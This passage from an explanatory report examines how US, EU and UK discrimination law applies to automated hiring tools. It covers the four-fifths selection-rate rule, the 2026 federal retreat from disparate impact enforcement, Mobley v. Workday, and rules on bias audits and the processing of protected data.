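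One reason is that the ratio ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the second firm's result. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the difference.

The shortlist of 15 men and 5 women has a ratio of 0.5, far below the threshold. But a random draw from the pool would include five women or fewer about 11% of the time, so the gap wouldn't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the employer filled four vacancies from similar pools with the same result, the ratio would still be 0.5, but chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. An employer that checks each vacancy separately could miss a disparity that a plaintiff would find by combining the results.

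In very large samples, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The ratio of selection rates also depends on how selective the employer is. Hiring 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.75, while hiring 90% and 73% passes, although the second gap affects far more people.

Raghavan and Kim are more worried about developers who use the ratio as a target when building a model:

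- A model that scores people at random would pass, since the test takes no account of whether predictions are right.
- A vendor can pass by adding well-qualified women to its test data, which does nothing for real applicants. It can also avoid a significant result by using a small dataset.
- A model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later.
- For a tool that recommends ten people from a platform, nobody has applied, so the vendor has some freedom to choose the pool that gives the best ratio.

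Raghavan and Kim still see value in comparing selection rates. Because the comparison doesn't use labels, biased performance ratings can't distort it. It also pushes firms to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, and such models often exist. But developers have data on how past employees performed, which courts usually lack. Raghavan and Kim therefore want audits before deployment to also check whether the same score means the same performance in each group and whether the model predicts equally well for each.

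### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a lower priority (Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", as identified in Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then asked the Justice Department whether the way it had been applying the statute's disparate impact provisions was constitutional. On 9 June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered that it was not and named the Uniform Guidelines as part of the problem.

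The Justice Department objects that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines made employers liable for unequal results without regard to their likely intent. According to the department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, this pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid liability. The National Law Review reports that the department's opinion also puts more of the burden of proof on plaintiffs, who would have to show that a practice is unreasonable and that it caused the disparity.

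The example shows why critics worry about quotas. An employer could raise the four-fifths ratio from 0.5 to 0.81 by replacing two men with two women, without finding out whether anything was wrong with the model. But disparate impact law doesn't require the swap. The employer can instead show that the model is job-related or look for a better one, and under another part of Title VII, employers don't have to give preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. Ending disparate impact liability would remove the temptation to use quotas, but also much of the legal pressure to check whether a model that rejects most women predicts anything useful.

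The EEOC has acted on several fronts since the opinion:

- On 30 June it rescinded decades-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. Bent's defence rests partly on EEOC rules about such plans, and the Office of Legal Counsel considers the agency's guidelines on them inconsistent with Title VII.
- On 21 July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and job category. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports its argument that enforcement doesn't need the data and that collecting them may encourage discrimination.
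- It has sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines. The description in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* fits the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths ratio.

The EEOC has also voted to rescind its guidance on screening people by arrest and conviction records, a long-standing concern in disparate impact law.

The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. Former EEOC leaders have called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stopped testing its model because the federal government had lost interest could still lose a lawsuit brought by a rejected applicant. An employer that responded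 to a poor test result by imposing a quota would now face a federal agency more likely to side with the men the quota displaced.

### The Workday case

The best-known private case is Mobley v. Workday, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). The suit alleges that the tools discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants.

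Workday sells software to employers and didn't decide whether to hire Mobley. But in July 2024 the court allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by doing part of their screening. It dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 it let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. These rulings did not decide whether the software discriminates, and in August 2026 Bramwell (2026), in *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*, still described the discrimination as an allegation.

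The agency theory affects the choice of intervention. If only employers are liable, they usually can't retrain the model and have to adjust its output. If vendors are liable too, the companies that control the training data and code have a direct reason to de-bias the model.

### City and state rules

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Before using a covered tool, an employer must have an independent audit from the past year and publish a summary that includes each group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the example would have to publish its ratio of 0.5 but could keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination law. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so they wouldn't reveal the problem the older applicants allege in the Workday case.

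California's civil rights regulations on automated decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to these systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. Whether an employer tested a system for bias, and how it responded to the results, can count as evidence in a case, so Californian employers have a legal reason to keep testing even as federal agencies withdraw. Under separate state privacy rules, covered businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must meet new notice and access duties from 1 January 2027. Public employers in California also face a constitutional ban on preferences by race or sex, which makes output constraints especially risky for them.

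Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Its definition of discrimination excluded using a system solely to widen an applicant pool for diversity or to test for bias. The legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026, and employers should check the current text before relying on those exceptions.

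### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination from indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. But it more explicitly allows positive action, meaning measures that favour an under-represented group.

The most relevant decision on shortlists is Badeck (2000), in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted a rule for public employers in the German state of Hesse. In jobs where women were under-represented, employers should interview at least as many qualified women as men, or all the qualified women who applied. In Abrahamsson, the same year, the Court rejected a Swedish rule that could give the job itself to a woman less qualified than a male candidate. Reserving eight of 20 interview places for qualified women is therefore easier to defend in the EU than in the United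 States, though national laws differ.

British law is stricter. Under section 159 of the Equality Act 2010, an employer may prefer a candidate from an under-represented group only if that person is "as qualified as" the other and the preference is proportionate. The employer may not have a policy of favouring the group, so software that moved women up automatically would probably break this rule. Treating close scores as ties may not make the preference lawful. Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who passed its interview as equally qualified, though it could have ranked them more finely, and then gave preference to under-represented groups. An employment tribunal ruled against the force in 2019.

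Data-protection law adds further limits, which are stricter for some attributes than for others. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories of data that need extra justification, but sex and age aren't. An employer can therefore count women much more easily than ethnic minorities. The British Data Protection Act 2018 allows employers to process some special categories to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about particular people. An employer could use this permission to check whether its model disadvantages Black applicants, but not to re-rank them.

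The EU's AI Act, which treats recruitment software as high-risk, has a similar effect. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must restrict access to the data, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. The permission supports testing and retraining a model, but it doesn't clearly cover looking up each new applicant's ethnicity to fill a target.

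The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for recruitment and similar uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and extending the permission on bias correction to other AI systems. The 2026 date holds unless such an amendment took effect first, so a provider needs to check the current text before relying on Article 10(5).
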